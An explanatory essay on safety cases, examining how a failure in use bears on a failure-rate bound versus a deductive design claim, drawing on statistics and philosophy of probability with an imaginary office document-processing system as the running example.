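# When a failure-rate bound is breached: whether the safety case is refuted, and how probabilistic and deductive arguments differ

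## What a failure-rate bound in a safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British Defence Standard 00-56 gives a much-cited version of this definition. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted it in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Offshore oil adopted it after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash around the same time, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal, and the people who build and run the system have to argue that they have met it.

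More recently, safety cases have spread to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found a sharp rise in publications from 2024 onwards. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, though they add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities make systems safer either.

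A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that may be true or false. Evidence is a record of what someone observed or worked out, such as a test log or a design analysis. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of engineers who test software at random and conclude that it is reliable. Their conclusion depends on the smaller claims that they can tell a passed test from a failed one, that they followed a sound procedure, and that the software they tested is the software they intend to install.

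An argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is inductive if the premises support the conclusion but could all be true while the conclusion is false. As an example of a deductive argument, Lee and colleagues reason that an AI system with no access to an external network cannot leak sensitive data. Reasoning from a sample of tests to behaviour in use is inductive, however large the sample. Bloomfield and Rushby would like engineers to make every step deductive where they can, by adding the missing assumption to the argument as another claim that needs evidence. A failure in use affects deductive and statistical arguments differently, so it matters which kind supports a given claim.

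### Runs, rates and the operational profile

A run, which engineers also call a demand, is one occasion on which the system must work. The failure rate is the probability that the system fails on a run under stated conditions of use. A failure-rate bound is the claim that this probability is at most a given number.

A computer program can be given a probability of failure because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a failure or when those inputs will occur. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) make this argument in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recalling that some software experts once dismissed the idea because the same input in the same circumstances always produces the same result. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system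 meets and how often it meets each. If that mix changes, the failure rate can change even when the code stays the same.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the example of critical software with a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records of past use contain no such combination. A customer's inputs otherwise match those records but occasionally include the combination, and when they do, the software fails.

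### From a clean test to a bound

Suppose engineers run the system n times and see no failure. If the failure rate is p, one run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. To find the rate at which a clean test has only a 5% chance, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

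The upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the rate above which a test of n runs had less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or no complications. After zero events in n patients, the risk might still be as high as 3/n. They gave the rule for n above 30. It is cautious because it always gives a slightly higher value than the exact formula. For 30 runs without a failure, it gives 10% instead of 9.5%.

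Srivastava (2026) calculates the exact counts in *R-BED*, a framework for evaluating AI systems. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1 in 10 takes 29 clean trials, 1 in 100 takes 299, and 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, so each tenfold tightening of the bound requires about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence to 99% requires only about half as many trials again, because the 3 in the shortcut becomes 4.6. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a bound of 1 in 1,000 then takes 4,602 clean runs. Testing becomes impractical for the strictest requirements. Bishop and colleagues mention a target of one failure in a billion hours for certain flight-critical electronics, which would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years on a single unit.

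Bounds from different documents may not be directly comparable, because some are one-sided and others two-sided. The formula above puts the whole 5% on one side, since only a rate that is too high is a concern. Some analysts instead quote the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and gives a looser bound. For 60 clean runs, the one-sided formula gives 0.049, while Srivastava's two-sided figure is 0.060.

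The actual failure rate may be well below the bound because, in Srivastava's words, "a bound is not a measurement". A system that never fails will complete 3,000 runs without a failure, but a system that fails once in 10,000 runs will also do so about three times in four. A clean result is therefore not enough to distinguish the two systems, and both have failure rates below the bound of 1 in 1,000.

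The calculation also depends on conditions that it cannot establish. The runs must be independent, with nothing left in memory from the previous run, and the failure rate must stay constant. Every failure must be detected. Inputs must occur as often in testing as they will in use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar. Bishop and colleagues point out that an assessor who doubts any of these conditions should have less confidence in the bound than the formula gives, and that working out how much less is likely to involve expert judgment.

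These bounds matter because engineers use them in larger calculations. A factor of ten in one such bound affected the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK in the early 1990s. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software in the reactor's primary protection system was required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the safety case for the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system for which a stronger claim could be made. The regulators accepted the software on the revised figure, relying on the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the code. A large statistical test supported 1 in 1,000 at a high confidence level, but only after they had licensed the reactor.

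### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level is how often the method that produced a bound gives a true bound, over repeated use. A 95% confidence level does not mean that this particular bound has a 95% probability of being true. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this misreading the fundamental confidence fallacy. They quote Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who laid the foundations of confidence interval theory in the 1930s, as answering "obviously in the negative" to the question of whether one may attach the percentage to an interval already computed from a sample.

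Two imaginary laboratories test every system for 3,000 runs. If a system completes them without failing, the laboratory certifies with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 runs. The first laboratory receives only poor systems, which fail once in 500 runs. Nearly all of them fail during the test, but about one in 400 passes, and every certificate this laboratory issues is false. The second laboratory receives only good systems, which fail once in 10,000 runs. About three-quarters of them pass, and every certificate is true. The 95% confidence is correct at both laboratories because it means that at most one test in twenty ends in a false certificate, whatever systems arrive. It is not the proportion of certificates that are true. Calculating the probability that a given certificate is true also requires knowing or assuming what kind of systems the laboratory receives.

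A clean test does justify an either-or claim. Morey and colleagues cite Arthur Bowley, who told Neyman that either the quantity lies within the limits or an improbable event has occurred, though he also wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". After 3,000 clean runs, either the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 or the test gave a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

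Few people find the correct reading of a confidence level intuitive. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found widespread misunderstandings in every group. Specialists in software reliability sometimes misstate confidence levels too. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question.

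That reading is approximately correct if an assessor begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which helps explain why the mistake does so little visible harm. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is then 0.999^3001, or just under 5%, almost exactly what the confidence calculation gives. But the agreement depends on the starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance that the system fails in more than half of its runs, a strange thing to believe about a finished product.

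### An example, with three operating records

Take an imaginary system that processes documents for a large office, inside the office's own network. One document is one run, and a run fails if the system mishandles the document in a way that could do harm. Before installing it, the developers draw 3,000 documents at random from the work they expect it to do, and the system handles all of them without a failure. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.000998. In the safety case the developers make two claims:

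- The system fails in at most 1 run in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
- The system cannot send a document outside the network.

They base the failure-rate bound on the 3,000 test runs. They argue from the design that a document cannot leave the system, because the system has no connection to any outside network and a document can leave only over such a connection. If both premises are true, the conclusion is also true, and this argument doesn't depend on the test runs.

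Now the system goes into use, and the operators log every run and every failure. Their record might turn out in any of these ways:

- Record A: one failure, at the 50th run.
- Record B: 25 failures in 10,000 runs.
- Record C: one failure, in which a document leaves the network.

Records A and B contain only ordinary failures, which the developers allowed for when they claimed a rate above zero.

### Four things that "the bound was violated" can mean

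Someone who sees any of these records is likely to say that the bound was violated, but that phrase can describe at least four different situations.

It may mean only that a failure happened. A bound above zero leaves room for failures. A system that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000 will produce about ten of them in 10,000 runs, and nobody who understood the claim should be surprised when one arrives. (They may well be appalled, depending on what the failure did.)

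A breach may mean that the observed frequency, failures divided by runs so far, exceeds the number in the claim. The frequency is calculated from the log, whereas the failure rate is a probability, and the two can differ considerably when there have been few runs. If the claimed bound is 1 in 1,000, any failure in the first 999 runs pushes the frequency above the bound at that moment. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of such an early failure, so a reviewer who compared the frequency with the bound after each run would reject most systems that just meet the claim.

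Someone more careful may mean that the data give reason to reject the bound, because a record this bad would be too improbable to put down to chance if the rate really were 1 in 1,000 or lower. To say this, a reviewer has to calculate that probability and decide how low is too low, preferably before looking at the log. Even then, the record is still possible if the claim is true, so the reviewer has grounds to stop relying on the bound but hasn't shown that it is false. Srivastava's terms for test results are similarly cautious. A claim is "unresolved" if the upper confidence bound from a test is above the maximum tolerable rate, and "refuted" only if evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.

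Or the speaker may mean that something happened that the developers had ruled out. The developers claimed that documents could not leave the network, so there is no frequency to compare and no level of improbability to choose. Strictly speaking, "the bound" is the wrong name for the claim that failed, because the failure rate may still be well under 1 in 1,000 when a document gets out.

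## What a failure shows against a deductive argument and against a statistical one

In record C, a document gets out of the office network, which the developers had argued could not happen. If both of their premises were true (no outside connection, and no other way out), the document would still be inside. It isn't, so at least one premise is false.

Logicians call this step modus tollens. If P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing* (Widaman, 2023) illustrates it with the weather. Rain needs clouds, so if the sky has no clouds, whatever is falling is not rain. In the same way, one escaped document shows that the developers' claim that a document cannot leave is false, even if the system had handled ten million documents without a leak before that one.

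Modus tollens shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Somebody may have plugged in a cable, or the system may have copied the document to a backup disk that a contractor took home. Widaman borrows from the psychologist Paul Meehl a list of everything a scientific prediction relies on: the core theory, auxiliary theories, assumptions about the instruments, the conditions of the experiment, and the assumption that all else is equal. When the prediction fails, logic shows only that something on the list is wrong, and working out which item takes more evidence.

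The step from a failure to a false premise also works only if the argument was valid. Suppose the developers had argued only from the missing connection, without stating that a document can leave no other way. Their one premise could be true and someone could still take a document home on the backup disk.

A false premise does not show that the claim is false. Suppose an auditor finds, before anything has leaked, that the system does have an outside connection. One premise is false, but the claim is still true if a firewall is stopping every document. The auditor has undermined the claim, because no argument now supports it, but has not refuted it.

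### A failure under a failure-rate bound

The developers also claimed that the system fails in at most 1 run in 1,000, which they inferred from 3,000 test runs without a failure. In record A, the system fails on its 50th run in use. This could happen in two ways, and neither is much like record C.

The failure rate may be within the bound. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 1 in 200 chance of failing at least once in its first 50. If that happened, the office was unlucky, and the developers claimed nothing false.

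The rate may instead be above the bound, say 1 in 800. The claim is then false, but that doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. A system with that rate completes 3,000 runs without a failure a little over 2% of the time, and the developers' test may have been one of those times. They drew the documents at random, the runs were independent, and they would have noticed any failure. They drew a false conclusion from true statements about the sample, which is possible only in an inductive argument.

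Investigators should therefore expect different findings for the two kinds of argument. After record C, there is a false premise to find. After record A, even if the rate later turns out to be too high, they may find no mistake in the test because there was none.

### "Probabilistic" does not mean "inductive"

A claim is probabilistic because of its content, whereas an argument is inductive because of the step from its premises to its conclusion. So deductive arguments don't always deal in certainties, or inductive ones in probabilities, though specialists sometimes use the words as if they did. Kyburg and Teng (2009), in *Semantics*, list "probabilistic reasoning" as another name for inductive reasoning.

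If a system's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and its runs are independent, it will fail ten times on average in 10,000 runs, and the chance that it never fails is 0.999^10000, or about 1 in 22,000. These conclusions about probabilities follow from the premises by arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept them. Inferring a failure rate from 3,000 clean runs, however, is inductive. In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg recalls that reasoning from a population to a sample was called direct inference, and reasoning from a sample to a population was called inverse inference. Statisticians found direct inference unproblematic, but it needs general premises about the population, and only inverse inference seemed able to supply them.

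The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) calls the distinction between probability logic and inductive logic the most important in its subject. According to the entry, the dominant view is that probability logic belongs entirely to deductive logic. On this view, a probability logician works out what must be true of some probabilities, given others. An inductive logician studies arguments such as "the first thousand swans I saw were white, so all swans are white". There is some dispute about how closely the two fields are related, since inductive logicians use probabilities heavily.

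The conclusion of the swan argument contains no probability, so a single black swan refutes it by modus tollens, just as one escaped document refutes the developers' claim. But the thousand reports of white swans remain true. Suppose the developers had no argument from the design, and had watched 3,000 documents stay inside the network and concluded that documents never leave. Record C would refute that conclusion too, but every premise would still be true.

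A deductive argument can also have a conclusion about a rate. Suppose the system mishandles a document only if its reader misreads the document and its checker then misses the error. If the reader misreads 1 document in 100 and the checker misses 1 in 10 of those errors, it follows deductively that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A single failure doesn't refute this conclusion, because it is a claim about a rate. But if the office concludes from a longer record that the rate is really 1 in 400, it must also conclude that at least one of the component figures is wrong or that the system has some other way to fail.

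A failure refutes a claim only if the claim ruled that failure out. Even then, it shows that a premise was false only if the argument for the claim was deductive.

### Certain inference to an uncertain conclusion, and the reverse

Kyburg (1996), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, draws a related contrast, using two forms of argument that he takes from Carl Hempel. In one of them, the inference is certain and the conclusion is a probability. If the probability of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 30%, and rain would make the ground wet, then the probability of wet ground is between 20% and 100%. (The upper figure is so high because the ground might get wet in some other way.)

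His more detailed example of this form is a medical test. In a pool of patients, 60% carry a virus. The test is positive for 90% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. Out of every 100 patients, 54 carriers and 8 non-carriers test positive, so the probability that a patient with a positive result carries the virus is 54/62, or 87%. The reasoning is ordinary deduction, even though the conclusion leaves the patient in some doubt.

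In the other form, the conclusion has no probability attached, and the uncertainty is in the inference. An example is "The probability of rain is 95%, so the picnic will be a disaster." The 95% describes how strongly the premise supports the conclusion, which a later forecast could overturn. Someone who reasons this way has only stopped taking the alternative seriously for the time being.

Kyburg argues that people need both forms, even though this one may look like a sloppy version of the first. To decide whether to hold the picnic, they need the probability of rain. A theory of the weather gives that probability in terms of the actual air pressure, but they have only a barometer reading. Before they can use the theory, they have to conclude from the reading that the pressure has a particular value.

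A failure-rate bound comes from the second form, and Kyburg gives the classical statistical inference of Neyman and Pearson as an example of that form. The developers conclude that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the 95% applies to the inference that led them to this conclusion. From the bound they can deduce, for example, that the chance of any failure in the first 50 runs is at most 4.9%.

Record A doesn't contradict the developers' bound or the 4.9% that follows from it. But if a manager had read the 4.9% and announced that the first 50 documents would go through without trouble, Record A would refute the manager's claim, which ruled out any failure in those documents.

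In principle, one can remove the uncertain inferences from an argument. Instead of concluding from the barometer that the pressure has a certain value, one can add the barometer's error rate to the premises and deduce a slightly different probability of rain. Kyburg shows how to do this but advises against always doing it, because people don't argue that way, the calculations take a lot of work, and treating something as settled can be worth the loss of flexibility. Safety engineers make the same choice whenever they accept a test result and build the next part of a safety case on it.

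### How doubt about the premises reaches the conclusion

The developers have inspected the system for outside connections, but they cannot be certain it has none, because inspectors can miss things. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, which leaves open what it guarantees when they are only very likely.

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give an answer. They define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is then at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the result to Patrick Suppes in 1966.)

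The proof is short, and it begins with modus tollens. If the conclusion C is false, at least one of the premises P1 to Pn is false. So C cannot be more likely to be false than it is likely that some premise is false. And the probability that some premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, because adding them up counts any case in which two premises are false twice. Writing U for uncertainty:

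U(C) ≤ probability that some premise is false ≤ U(P1) + … + U(Pn)

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) has a student demonstrate part of this with a matchbox. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 of the length of the box, lie lengthwise inside it. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 of the box's length. Likewise, if one premise has a probability of 90% and another has a probability of 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

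If a deductive argument has two premises, each 99% probable, its conclusion is at least 98% probable. With ten such premises the lower bound falls to 90%, and with a hundred it falls to zero. These bounds can't be raised without further assumptions, because if the argument needs every premise and no two are ever false together, the conclusion can be as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Assuming the premises are independent barely helps with ten, where the probability that all are true is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. It helps more with a hundred, where that probability is 37%.

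Adams and Levine regard an assumption of independence as inductive. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it looks purely deductive but is useless without such an assumption. Suppose the office also encrypts its documents, so that either the encryption or the missing connection would be enough to keep them private. The developers put the doubt about each protection at 5%. If the two are independent, the doubt about privacy is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But the same careless technician might disable both, and without assuming independence, we can deduce only that the doubt is at most 5%, the same as with one protection.

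Some arguments tolerate a few false premises. In a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 say they are Democrats. The answers deductively imply that exactly 629 are, but nobody should believe this, since a single wrong answer could make it false. Adams and Levine think it far more reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are Democrats, because that conclusion doesn't depend on any particular answer.

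The rule can also be applied in reverse to record C. Once the document is outside, the uncertainty of the conclusion is 100%, so the uncertainties of the two premises must add up to at least 100%. At least one premise now has a probability of 50% or more of being false, whatever the developers thought of them before.

### Why an improbable failure does not make the claim improbable

A failure as early as the one in record A would be very unlikely if the claim were true, but it does not follow that the claim is very unlikely to be true. A reviewer might mistakenly draw that conclusion through an argument that resembles modus tollens with probabilities added.

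Sober explains in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that modus tollens, unlike modus ponens, has no respectable probabilistic version. If X makes Y very probable, and X is all that one has learned, then one should think Y very probable. But an observation that would be very improbable under a theory does not by itself make the theory improbable. A card drawn at random from a normal deck has only a 1 in 52 chance of being the seven of hearts, yet drawing it is no reason to think the deck is probably abnormal. Sober uses this point against the argument that evolutionary theory must be false because complex organs would be so improbable under it.

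A theory can be correct even if it gives the observed result a probability far below 1 in 52. In Sober's example, a roulette wheel is spun 3,800 times and lands on double zero a hundred times, which is exactly the number to expect if the chance on each spin is 1 in 38. The probability of that particular sequence of results is (1/38)^100 × (37/38)^3700, which is a decimal point followed by two hundred zeros and then a 1. The sequence is still no reason to reject the theory that the chance is 1 in 38.

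Record A has the same feature. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the first failure falls exactly on the 50th run is just under 1 in 1,000. But no rate makes that outcome likely. Even at 1 in 50, the rate that makes it most probable, the chance is only about 0.7%. If a low probability were enough to discredit a claim, record A would discredit every possible failure rate.

A numerical example shows how wrong the reviewer's reasoning can be. Of 10,000 systems, 9,990 are good and fail on average once in 1,000 runs, while the other ten are bad and fail once in 100. If every system runs once, the expected number of failures is about ten among the good systems and 0.1 among the bad ones. A system that fails therefore has about a 99% chance of being good, even though a good system had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

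Sober also argues, using an example from the statistician Richard Royall, that an event can be improbable under a claim without counting against it even weakly. A valet fetches one of two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other, 0.0001% are. The first ball drawn from the urn he brings is white. That was improbable if he brought the 2% urn, yet it is strong evidence that he did, because it was far more improbable otherwise.

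For Sober, then, an observation is evidence only for one hypothesis over another, and it favours the one under which it was more probable. Record A favours a failure rate of 1 in 50 over 1 in 1,000 by nearly eight to one, and 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000 by nearly ten to one. On this view, we can say whether record A is evidence against the bound only after specifying an alternative rate.

He makes one exception. If a hypothesis entails that something won't happen, and it happens, the hypothesis is false, whether or not there is a rival to compare it with. Record C falls under this exception. A single failure therefore refutes the claim that a system never fails, but not a claim that it fails at some rate above zero, even one as low as once in a billion runs.

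In practice, a single failure can still be strong evidence against a statistical claim. If a developer claims one failure in a billion runs and the system fails within the first 50, the failure favours a rate of 1 in 1,000 over the claimed rate by about a million to one. The claim could still be true, but few people would keep relying on it. Sober rules out inferring "probably false" from "improbable if true". He leaves open when a reviewer should reject a claimed rate, and deciding that requires a rule with its own error rates.

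### Widaman's defence of probable modus tollens

The psychologists Paul Pollard and John Richardson, and later Jacob Cohen in a much-cited 1994 paper, criticized the logic of significance tests with an argument about the US Congress. If a person is American, that person is probably not a member of Congress. This person is a member of Congress. So this person is probably not American. The inference is invalid, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, since every member of Congress must be a citizen.

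Widaman replies that these critics put the probability in the wrong place. In his version, the "if" premise has no exceptions, but the observation is uncertain. For example, if a person is a member of Congress, that person is American. This person is probably not American, because the passport looks forged. So this person is probably not a member of Congress. He holds that researchers reason this way when they test a hypothesis. In his view, their theory implies that a result will occur, and they can infer from their data only that it probably did or probably didn't.

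His argument about the forged passport is valid, and the rule about uncertainties shows why. If being in Congress entails being American, then being in Congress can't be more probable than being American. This doesn't support the reviewer's argument about record A. Nobody doubts that the system failed at the 50th run, but the "if" premise is doubtful because a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will sometimes fail that early. To put record A into Widaman's form, the reviewer would have to claim, falsely, that a system within the bound never fails in its first 50 runs.

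Widaman concedes much of his position at the end of his paper. He says that a test gives the probability of the data given the hypothesis, never the probability of the hypothesis. When the data would be very improbable under the hypothesis, he thinks it reasonable to reject the hypothesis in favour of an acceptable alternative, while accepting that this decision may be wrong. Sober would have little to object to in this, apart from the question of how to choose the alternative.

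His form of argument does suit record C, which the operators know about only through their log. A log, like a barometer, can be wrong. Someone may have mislabelled a test file, for example, in which case the document never left. If a reviewer thinks it 90% likely that the entry is correct, then it is at least 90% likely that one of the developers' premises is false. Doubt about the log makes the conclusion less certain, but the reasoning is as good as it was when the failure was certain.

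### Safety cases that leave no room for surprises

Some engineers would like safety cases to work as much like record C's argument as possible. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires that a case be indefeasible, meaning that its developers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. He takes the idea from the theory of knowledge and illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The office could be in the same position. If someone connected a cable a year ago and no document happens to have gone out over it, everyone is right to think that the documents have stayed inside, but only by luck.

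To get rid of luck, Rushby divides a case into two kinds of step. In the steps that rest directly on evidence, assessors weigh test results and inspections, with explicit probabilities if necessary, until a claim is credible enough to treat as settled. Every step above those must be deductive, much as he and Bloomfield ask in *Assurance 2.0*. Engineers often object that an argument about hazards can't be deductive because a list of hazards may always be incomplete. Rushby answers that they should add the premise "these are the only hazards", which makes the step valid and shows reviewers which claim to question. He thinks leaving a step inductive means admitting that an assumption is missing without knowing what it is or how much it matters.

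He concedes that, strictly speaking, every safety case is inductive, because nobody knows everything. His method collects the inductive doubt in the steps that rest directly on evidence.

Rushby's standard is that there should be no surprises after the system goes into use. Record A meets it, because the developers had allowed for ordinary failures. Record C is the kind of surprise he wants to exclude, and it shows that the case was never indefeasible, even if its authors were conscientious. It's hard to tell beforehand whether a case is indefeasible. Rushby says he doesn't see how to measure how rigorously a team has searched for objections, and he recommends searching "as rigorously as feasible".

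He also distinguishes a faulty system from a failing one, and this has an odd consequence for record A. A system without faults never fails, while a faulty one fails only when it meets one of its faults. The probability of failure on a run is therefore

P(fails) = P(fails, if faulty) × P(faulty)

He observes that nuclear regulators used to assume that protection software was faulty and asked for enough testing to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If they had been 90% confident that the software had no faults, testing to 1 in 100 would have given them the same figure, because the remaining 10% chance of a fault multiplied by 1 in 100 is 1 in 1,000.

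Suppose the office's developers had reached their bound that way. The first failure, if genuine, would prove that the system has a fault. The 90% would drop to zero and only the 1 in 100 would remain, so record A would weaken the claim tenfold in a single run. Record A refuted nothing when the same bound came from 3,000 clean tests. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the developers arrived at a bound before judging what a failure does to it.

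### Mixed arguments, and the complaint that estimates are not guarantees

Rushby thinks indefeasibility credible only where both the system and its surroundings are predictable, as they are for traditional aircraft systems, and he doubts that many newer systems qualify. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that AI systems don't. Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and a supplier may update the model without telling the people who wrote the safety case. A case for such a system, they say, has to combine several kinds of reasoning: deductive about its design, inductive about its behaviour in tests, statistical about the remaining uncertainty, and abductive about the measures that reduce risk. (An abductive argument infers whatever would best explain the evidence.)

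This is a reasonable description of what developers can support, but it means that a failure will affect one case in several ways at once. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that engineers impose from outside, such as cutting off network access, from limits inside the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse. The office's case could rest on either. In one version, the developers claim that documents can't leave because there is no connection. In the other, they claim that the model always refuses to send documents out, because it refused in every test. Record C refutes both claims. In the first version, it also proves that a premise was false, so the developers can look for a cable or a disk. In the second, the model may have refused in every test, and the only error may be generalising from those tests.

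Engineers who are sceptical of formal proofs of AI safety object to deductive safety arguments in general, because a proof is about symbols, such as a program or a mathematical model of the world. Whether a document leaves a building depends on cables, disks and people, and we can only estimate how these will behave. An estimate that something will happen very rarely is useful, but calling it a guarantee that it will never happen misleads anyone who relies on it.

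The objection is correct about confidence. If the developers' two premises come from inspections that are each 99% reliable, they should state no more than 98% confidence that a document cannot leave. The remaining 2% is their doubt about whether that claim is true, not a failure rate that permits two documents in every hundred to leave. When a document gets out in record A, the developers can reply that they had allowed for a few, because they had claimed a rate, but they can't give that reply in record C, where they claimed that no document could leave.

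## Deciding whether the operating record contradicts the claimed rate

However bad the record, the developers could reply that they had allowed for a few failures. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could still mishandle 9,000 of its first 10,000 documents. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, and he recognised that statements about probability pose a serious difficulty for this view because they rule out no finite record. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, quote his admission that such statements are "impervious to strict falsification". More data doesn't remove the difficulty, because if the next 10,000 documents go just as badly, the combined record is still possible.

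Popper's answer was that scientists decide to treat very improbable outcomes as ruled out. Olszewski and Sandroni trace the principle to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1843. Someone who tosses a coin and sees only heads eventually rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair, although a fair coin could behave that way. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) points out that Popper was reluctant to name the probability at which this should happen. But he did add a condition, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes in *Comment on Falsification*, that scientists should reject a theory only when they have found an effect they can reproduce, and not because of a few stray observations. If the office's 25 failures in 10,000 runs were bad luck for a system that meets the bound, the next 10,000 runs should produce about ten failures. If they produce about 25 again, the office should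 conclude that the system does not meet the bound.

In her comment, Mayo replies to Sober, who doubts that a theory can be falsified if it doesn't deductively entail what is observed. She thinks it can, because otherwise scientists could reject little beyond trivial claims. Observations are fallible too, so even a supposedly deductive falsification depends on accepting a report that might be wrong. The log entry in record C could be wrong, but doubt about whether a document got out is different from doubt about whether 25 failures were bad luck.

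### Which outcomes to rule out

Donald Gillies, a philosopher of probability, turned Popper's decision into an explicit rule. He began with a crude version, credited to d'Alembert and Buffon, that treats a hypothesis as falsified if the observed event has a low probability under it. Any particular long sequence of coin tosses is improbable, like Sober's sequence of roulette results, so this version would always falsify the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Gillies therefore required the falsifying outcomes to have a low combined probability and each to be improbable compared with the other possible outcomes. For example, at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the most likely numbers of failures in 10,000 runs are close to ten, and exactly ten failures is more than 4,000 times as probable as exactly 25.

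The verdict can still depend on how a reviewer describes the data. Genin recounts that the statistician Jerzy Neyman and later the philosopher Michael Redhead raised this problem, and that competing conventions can give conflicting verdicts on every sample. In Record A, for example, the most likely number of failures in 50 runs at the claimed limit is zero, and one failure is only about a twentieth as probable. But if the reviewer describes the same record by when the first failure came, the most likely result is the first run, and the 50th is 95% as probable, so the record does not look unusual.

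Neyman and Egon Pearson dealt with this by requiring the tester to state an alternative. The tester chooses a set of outcomes that is improbable if the hypothesis is true and as probable as possible if the alternative is true. Gillies objected that this restricts the alternatives artificially. Genin adds that even under this restriction, usually no single set is best against every alternative, so the tester has to favour some alternatives over others.

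A failure-rate bound is an exception to that last difficulty. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) gives the formula that shows why. If a record has k failures in n independent runs, the probability of the record at a rate p1, divided by its probability at a rate p0, is

(p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − k)

Whenever p1 is higher than p0, this ratio rises with every extra failure. So whichever higher rate the reviewer has in mind, the best test rejects the bound when the number of failures reaches some threshold, which the reviewer must choose. For 10,000 runs at the claimed limit, 15 or more failures have about an 8% chance and 16 or more have about a 4.9% chance. The lowest threshold that keeps the chance of rejecting a true bound to at most 5% is therefore 16. A system that fails on average twice in 1,000 runs would reach that threshold about 84% of the time.

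### Comparing two rates

The statistician Richard Royall, whose urns Sober borrowed, would not reject a hypothesis on its own. Like Sober, he thinks that data can only favour one hypothesis over another. His law of likelihood measures how strongly the data do so by the ratio of their probabilities under the two hypotheses. The formula above gives that ratio for two failure rates. Record B favours 2.5 in 1,000 over 1 in 1,000 by about 2,700 to 1. It also favours 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by more than a hundred trillion to 1, so whether it counts for or against the claimed limit depends on which other rate the limit is compared with.

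Mayo attacks this position in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*. She begins with an example that Royall discusses. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and sees the ace of diamonds. This was certain to happen if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and had a 1 in 52 chance with a normal deck, so the evidence favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Whatever the card, there is a trick deck that would have made it certain. Royall accepts that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, and says we remain unconvinced only because we thought such a deck very unlikely to begin with.

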